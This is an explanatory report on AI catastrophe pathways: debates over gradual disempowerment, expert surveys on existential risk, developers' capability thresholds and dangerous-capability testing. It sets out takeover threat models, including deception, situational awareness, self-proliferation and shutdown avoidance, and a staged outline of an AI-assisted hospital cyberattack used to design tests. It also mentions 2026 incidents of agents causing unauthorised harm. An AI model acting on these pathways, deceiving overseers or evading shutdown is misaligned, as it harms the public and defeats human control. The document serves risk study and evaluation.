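Davidson, the Forethought researcher who studies coups, thinks people would probably avoid gradually losing control if their AI were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. With aligned AI, presidents and chief executives could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where events were heading. Only a few dozen people might need to coordinate, and they would have strong reasons to do so. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from better AI, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement.

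Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not any particular official, so even top officials could end up approving decisions they did not make. Davidson asked why those officials would not notice and change the AI's goals. Another reply was that leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones.

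Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view, in which companies stop selling truthful AI on some subjects because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. The study used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In some, users asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word.

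Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, was possible in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems were rated more positively than average. Companies that train models on user ratings could therefore make them worse at giving unwelcome warnings. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. The study provides little evidence about whether a president would use such a model, and it mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next.

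Truthful advice would help most where people do not understand what is happening. It would help less in the ministry, because the minister could believe every warning and still decide that 1,000 caseworkers cost too much.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson points out that people could lose their wages but keep their wealth. They would still own companies, land and chips, and could have AI invest for them. AI systems might earn little beyond the cost of the computing power they run on, and governments could tax whatever else they earned. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will keep the political power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

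Kulveit and his co-authors reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can still work, but if nobody can earn wages, losing property could mean losing everything. Kulveit and his co-authors also cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out rich. In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit added that the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through rebellions and executions. The example therefore shows that rulers can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not that they can lose that power without anyone noticing.

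Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that they depend less on yearly payments from the state. However, a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the investments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys other ways to share income as wages become less important.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce protest movements and political conflict, which can slow a trend or reverse it. Kulveit et al. answer that restrictions on AI reduce profits, so companies would try to evade them and countries that imposed them could fall behind. Resistance would probably work best early, while strikes still hurt employers and governments still need taxpayers, but there is also the least evidence of a problem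 then.

### Existential, or merely unequal?

If a few owners and officials keep control, the result is extreme inequality, which could be terrible without disempowering humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. The ministry in year 10 meets only the first condition, because a determined government could still hire and train new caseworkers.

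Kulveit and colleagues think the process could cause human extinction, because other uses would compete for the resources that keep people alive and well. Davidson replies that keeping everyone now alive would cost a much richer economy very little. He finds it more plausible that people would survive while AI systems used most of the universe's resources for things of no value to people. That would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential includes those resources, even if nobody alive noticed a loss.

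### Attempts to model and measure the process

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that deal with visible crises and neglect long-term problems. Within 15 to 20 simulated years, the institutions' human skills fell too low to recover. Standard safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions, delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. These figures follow from Sahoo's assumptions about how delegation weakens institutions, not from observations of real ones, so they are not a forecast.

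*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes a way to measure human control that organisations could use today. It tracks "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough, which makes ten possible smallest coalitions. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they replace a third, none does, and the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves. People can also lose control while keeping every seat, if AI chooses the options they vote on. Counting votes misses this loss, so the report treats control of the agenda as a separate pathway.

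Figures on AI use are a poor substitute for such measures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost control of anything important. It suggests sending human overseers decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. The ministry could do this by adding 50 wrong decisions to the approvers' queue. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The ministry could test this by having one office handle claims without AI for a month each year.

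## Which pathways do experts find most plausible, and why do they disagree?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't count how often each pathway leads to one and have asked experts for their opinions instead. Specialists in existential risk spread their concern over several pathways, including takeover by misaligned AI and seizure of power by people. AI researchers in general more often name misuse or misinformation as their main worry. Estimates of the overall danger range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because experts are answering different questions.

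### How experts rank the pathways

In 2021, three researchers sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single system that quickly becomes powerful, and Christiano's two stories of failure. The remaining two were war and misuse. The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

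Individual respondents held strong opinions despite this even spread. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, every average would still have been about 17%. The actual answers were roughly midway between that extreme and complete agreement. Most respondents also had little confidence in their own figures.

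People attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk work answered another survey in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. They did not rank the pathways by likelihood, but 43 of the 59 wanted the field to do more work on people using AI to take over. Opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI.

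The group could hold those preferences without considering a human takeover more likely, because a field that already spends much of its effort on misalignment may gain more from studying something else. One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with a similar outlook and had recommended essays arguing for more attention to human takeover. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

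Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a broader group of 272 specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The specialists estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, both if governments and companies carried on as they were and if they took cost-effective precautions.

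| Risk | Current practices continue | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The differences in the middle column are too small to establish a ranking. The 95% confidence interval for centralisation of power, for example, runs from 12% to 25%. "Dangerous capabilities" also spans several pathways, since it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. Still, the table suggests these specialists take misuse and concentrated power about as seriously as misalignment.

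AI researchers as a whole have different priorities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, which the team counted separately. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

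Karanam considers this a corrective to media hype about extinction. It is good evidence of what researchers are thinking about, but weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name misinformation as a concern, because it is already doing harm.

### Estimates of the overall danger

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a very similar question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

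The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either side. For AI, Hadshar gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
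|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The accuracy of forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who were best at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Their success may be a sign of good judgement, although the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

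Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Christiano's estimate as 46%. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

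### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Survey | Who answered | Harm | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance survey, 2021 | 75 researchers | One scenario, assuming that AI has caused an existential catastrophe | No date | 10–12.5% for each of five scenarios |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 leaders in existential-risk work | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
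| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 specialists for each risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Karanam | 3,718 AI researchers | Whatever worries them most | No date | 3.4% name existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |

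The 2021 figures assume that an AI catastrophe occurs, so a scenario's overall probability is its figure multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who assigns a scenario 12% gives it an overall probability of 3% if they think a catastrophe has a 25% chance, or 0.6% if they think it has a 5% chance. The survey also counted any disaster that better use of AI would have prevented, which could include a nuclear war in which AI played no part.

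Saeri and colleagues' figures look alarming beside the tournament's, but they include far less severe harms. A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, and that is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Their specialists could therefore expect a catastrophe by 2030 and still think extinction very unlikely.

It is also wrong to add their 24 figures together, because the risks overlap and one cyberattack could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the probability of at least one happening would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

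Whether disempowerment counts as a catastrophe matters just as much. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. The tournament's extinction question leaves out every future in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines or a dictator, so its results are of little use for judging the risk of gradual disempowerment or coups.

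### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

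Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, but their opinions hardly changed.

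A follow-up to the tournament is stronger evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of the disagreement. In 2023, the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

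### Speed, and whether people fix problems in time

Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Hadshar reports figures from a survey conducted after the tournament. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and still six times as high with it. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern what AI does after AGI arrives.

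The groups also differed on how well society would respond to danger. Small differences in this belief can have a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose a potentially catastrophic fault appears once a year for 20 years. If people have a 99% chance of fixing each one in time, there is an 18% chance that they fail at least once. If they have a 90% chance, the figure is 88%.

Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

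These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and expected people to do badly once AI was much more capable than they were. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces the split over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect rather than moral values.

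The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known before 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Sceptics said they would respond much more to such demonstrations than to theory. They made their forecasts before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most relevant demonstrations so far.

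### The sceptics' own arguments

Sceptics in the tournament argued, as Vermeer at RAND has, that killing everyone would be extremely hard. They also argued that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting down people in remote places. This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than other catastrophes, but an AI could take control without killing those people.

Sceptics also expected people to defend themselves, partly with AI that improves security. They thought governments would regulate dangerous systems and that nobody would let AI run critical services while doing so seemed risky. Their opponents replied that organisations would hand over control because AI was so much more efficient. The sceptics' argument is stronger against a sudden takeover by an obviously unreliable system than against gradual disempowerment, where the systems may be reliable.

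Experts also disagree about the technology. Several of Field's respondents doubted that current methods could produce AGI. One wrote that language models have no motives of their own. Another objected to extrapolating from graphs, since the same reasoning applied to computer chips would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. A third thought the greater danger was slow damage to society, such as fake news and inequality. That is an objection to takeover scenarios, but it is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

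AI has progressed faster than doubters expected. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The claim that AI systems lack motives of their own is harder to judge, because the agents in the 2026 incidents caused unauthorised harm but showed no sign of long-term ambitions.

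Many sceptics still want precautions. One sceptic in the follow-up project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In Field's survey, 43% of respondents said that people overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

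### How much weight can these opinions bear?

People who answer a survey about catastrophe may be more worried than those who ignore it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and 2,778 responded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined because many of the questions took the danger for granted. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know if most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that her team contacted more people than before to make the sample more representative.

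Selection also affects the tournament's results. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

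The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably less affected by wording, but an effect this large is a reason to distrust small percentages from people who haven't.

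The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 tournament questions with known answers and found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so neither side can cite its short-term record as a reason to believe its forecast for 2100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

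A single percentage can also hide how little someone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% might have good evidence for that number, or might have picked it from a much wider range that they cannot rule out.

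Expert opinion is therefore more useful for deciding which pathways to investigate than for estimating their probability. The surveys show that serious concern extends well beyond a few well-known pessimists, and they give no good reason to prepare for only one pathway. But we can't tell from them whether the true risk is closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% or the summit's 25%, even after allowing for the different harms those figures describe.

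## Which capabilities would each pathway require?

Researchers can test whether an AI system is able to do what a pathway requires, although nobody can safely test whether it will cause a catastrophe. They list the skills a disaster scenario requires, find a way to measure each one, and decide what level would be dangerous. This works fairly well for hacking and weapons, where a few skills matter most, but badly for gradual disempowerment.

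### From a story to a test

A pathway has to specify the attacker as well as the disaster, because attackers start with different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, compares these resources to the rungs of a ladder. A government laboratory already has most of the rungs it needs to make a biological weapon, while a novice has very few. A model that adds three rungs might be enough for the laboratory but far too few for the novice.

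The next step is to work out what the AI must contribute to each pathway. Google DeepMind does this in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by examining the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability closely. The capability must have a plausible causal path to harm and be measurable by tests. The harm must be severe (defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

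Suppose a criminal group with ordinary programming skills wants to shut down hospitals across a country and demand a ransom. The group has a motive and some money, but it needs AI for the rest of what the attack requires.

| Step | What the AI has to do | Possible test | Level that might cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software | Search current versions of real programs | It succeeds on many programs without human help |
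| Spread | Move from one computer to the systems that run the hospital | Attack a simulated hospital network | It gains full control in some attempts |
| Stay hidden | Avoid security staff and their software | Repeat the attack with defenders watching | It often finishes before they can stop it |
| Cause lasting damage | Disable systems faster than staff can restore them | Attack a copy of the hospital's systems | Recovery takes weeks |

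The tests only approximate a real attack. The last test is probably the weakest, because nobody can run it on a working hospital, and a copy of one would leave out the nurses who switch to paper records.

The levels are harder to choose than the tests. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a 50% success rate, though that may look like a natural pass mark. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts on different hospitals have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. But the group would expect only about five successes, far fewer than a national shutdown would take. The right level therefore depends on how many hospitals have to fail before the harm becomes a catastrophe.

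Developers also need a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to catch models that might reach it before their next full assessment. For example, if a company tested its models every six months and the relevant ability doubled every three months, the alert threshold would have to be a quarter of the critical level.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

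Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine capabilities that developers should look for:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting security flaws, and avoiding detection inside a network.
- Deception: making people believe false things, and keeping track of what to hide from them.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not do.
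- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use influence when many groups are competing for it.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many connected steps, and adapting when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making existing ones better at dangerous tasks.
- Situational awareness: telling training, testing and ordinary use apart.
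- Self-proliferation: escaping from its surroundings, earning money and running other AI systems on rented computers.

They left out general skills such as understanding text, although every pathway relies on them. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine capabilities. A single model need not have them all, since a user, a hired worker or another AI might supply what is missing. As a rule of thumb, they consider a model highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. Developers would then need separate evidence that the model won't be misused and isn't misaligned.

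The table matches these capabilities to the main pathways. It is approximate, because each pathway has many versions.

| Pathway | Capabilities that matter most | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Situational awareness, deception, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | Harmful goals, and access to important systems |
| Biological attack | Weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning | A motive, materials and laboratory work |
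| Large cyberattack | Cyber-offence, long-horizon planning | A motive, and targets with weak defences |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Political strategy, persuasion, cyber-offence, weapons acquisition | Control of the AI, and often an army or government that depends on it |
| Gradual disempowerment | None in particular | AI that does ordinary work well, and widespread adoption |

AI development is missing from the middle column because it acts indirectly, by bringing all the other capabilities sooner.

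### Why gradual disempowerment fits badly

Gradual disempowerment depends more on how much work people hand over to AI than on any one ability. Suppose one ministry has handed its disability claims over to a model, while its counterpart abroad uses the same model only to draft letters. Any test of the model would give the same result in both countries, but only the first ministry would have trouble taking back control.

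Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural risks" of this kind because testing a model reveals little about them. OpenAI's conditions would probably exclude gradual disempowerment too, since the harm is not immediate and people could repair it in the early years. Tests of organisations are better suited to this pathway. One example is Moon and Boudreaux's count of the groups that can still make a decision without AI.

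Developers could include dependence in their policies, as Anthropic partly does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and evade oversight. But this threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, so it would not cover an honest AI system that a ministry depended on completely.

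### TakeOverBench

In January 2026, the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). It links four scenarios to the capabilities each requires and uses public benchmarks to estimate AI's progress towards them.

AI takeover with weapons of mass destruction, the first scenario, requires seven capabilities. Takeover through persuasion and manipulation requires six. Takeover by colluding AIs in powerful positions requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. The only capability listed for the self-improvement scenario is AI development, presumably because an AI that could improve itself would acquire the rest.

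Several of TakeOverBench's benchmarks are weak proxies for the capabilities these pathways require. For persuasion, its *Benchmarks* page uses MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to trick another AI into saying a secret word. Winning this game is weak evidence that a model could persuade a general to join a coup. For political strategy, the site uses a test of predicting future events, which measures understanding of politics but not the ability to influence it. The site has no benchmark for deception, which a treacherous turn requires.

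Many scores were also out of date. In April 2026, the scores for chemical weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation were 13 months old, and two of the three came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had replaced several times. An old score still gives a useful minimum, since newer models can probably do at least as well. The site shows each score's age to encourage researchers to rerun the tests.

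The most serious limitation is that nobody has agreed on how capable AIs must be before a scenario becomes possible. According to TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, takeovers like the one it describes become possible once AIs "have" the listed capabilities, but the site doesn't give a score at which an AI has them. The best model answered 48% of the questions on a virology test correctly. Even a model that scored 100% might not be able to make a weapon, because the test involves no laboratory work. According to the site, some scores may not reflect the real capability, and experts disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

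### Why an average is misleading

The nine scores on the site ranged from 12% to 85% and averaged 53%. Because the percentages measure different things, the average does not mean AI was halfway to a takeover. The 12% for long-horizon planning also depends on which task length the site counts as 100%.

Even if all the scores were comparable, averaging them would hide the lowest one, which matters most when a pathway requires every capability. Suppose a plan has four steps, each requiring a different capability, and each score is the chance of succeeding at that step, independent of the other steps.

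| Model | Scores on the four steps | Average | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 70% | 7% |
| B | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 13% |
| A, after its weakest skill improves | 90%, 90%, 90%, 60% | 82.5% | 44% |

Model A has a higher average than model B but is less likely to succeed. Improving model A's weakest skill raises its average by less than a fifth but makes it six times as likely to succeed. Danger can therefore increase suddenly even when average scores rise smoothly.

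Looking only at the lowest score can make a pathway seem more distant than it is, though. If model A could hire a person to do the fourth step, its low score there would hardly matter. Researchers therefore need to ask which missing skills someone else could supply. For example, it is easier to hire someone to do laboratory work than to hire someone who will stay loyal to a secret plan.

### Where three companies set their thresholds

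Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced AI by December 2025, and nine of those policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These thresholds most often covered biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The three leading American developers define their thresholds as follows.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
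|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Biology, higher level | Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Critical: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
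| Hacking | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost |

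Anthropic has not set a threshold for hacking capabilities, although its models broke into real organisations in 2026. METR quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company said that it was unclear where to set the threshold and that defenders might benefit from similar capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds for uncertainty, but outsiders have no published threshold to check models against.

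The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, the fifth would reach a five-point limit measured from the original baseline, but no model would reach it measured from its predecessor.

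The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and at the Critical level it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not introduce the required protections in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

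### Why thresholds describe effects

Most of these thresholds describe what a model would let someone do rather than a test score. Test scores become uninformative as models improve, but a description such as "helps novices make a weapon" still identifies the danger after researchers have replaced every test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because such tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

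The levels can also turn out to be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that the level it had set for this ability did not justify those safeguards.

Describing effects leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without AI and 15% complete it with AI. Their chance of success has risen by half, but 85% still fail. Two careful people could accept this result and still disagree about whether it counts as "meaningful" help.

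A model with uncertain abilities stays below a threshold if the company counts the threshold as reached only when it has proof, but needs stronger safeguards if the company has to rule the danger out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore began writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, even those it judged to be below the threshold.

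OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that recent tests and expert opinion meant the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after further tests, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. The level's definition refers to "many" well-defended systems but gives no number, so the tests alone could not settle the decision. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

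Some developers use numbers instead. The coding company Magic sets one of its hacking thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. This is more precise than "substantial" help, but someone still has to estimate the cost without AI. The AI company xAI requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions could check that figure, but it measures refusals rather than capability. A model could pass and still give dangerous help to anyone who got around the refusals.

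The companies mostly make these judgements themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and company leaders accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the company requires outside review in some cases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's latest policy, welcomes the new lower thresholds but criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

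## How are dangerous capabilities tested, and what have the tests found?

Testing directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold would often risk causing the harm, so testers rely on indirect evidence. In the cheapest kind of test, a model answers knowledge questions and testers compare its score with that of experts. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and has to finish a piece of work, such as breaking into a single program. In simulated environments, it has to link many steps, for example to take over a copy of a company's computer network. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI.

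| Kind of test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model can give good advice when someone asks a clear question | It probably could not guide a beginner |
| Agent tasks | It can do one part of the work itself | It got stuck with the tools and time it had |
| Simulated environments | It can carry out the whole plan against those defences | Some step stopped it, though perhaps not one that matters in reality |
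| Randomised trials | AI made those people more capable | AI helped little, or the trial was too small to detect the help |

Question tests were most useful while models still failed them, because a model that scores below experts is unlikely to bring a beginner up to expert level. METR (2026) notes that companies used this reasoning to help rule out biological risks until models began to outscore experts. A model that passes these tests is not necessarily dangerous, so companies now need stronger evidence.

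Randomised trials provide the best evidence on misuse because they include the person who would use the AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" usually means a change in human performance attributable to AI access. Trials need a comparison group to show that AI caused the change, since people who practise something for eight weeks get better at it anyway. A takeover by misaligned AI needs no human user, so simulated environments are the closest test of that pathway.

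### Biology on paper and on screen

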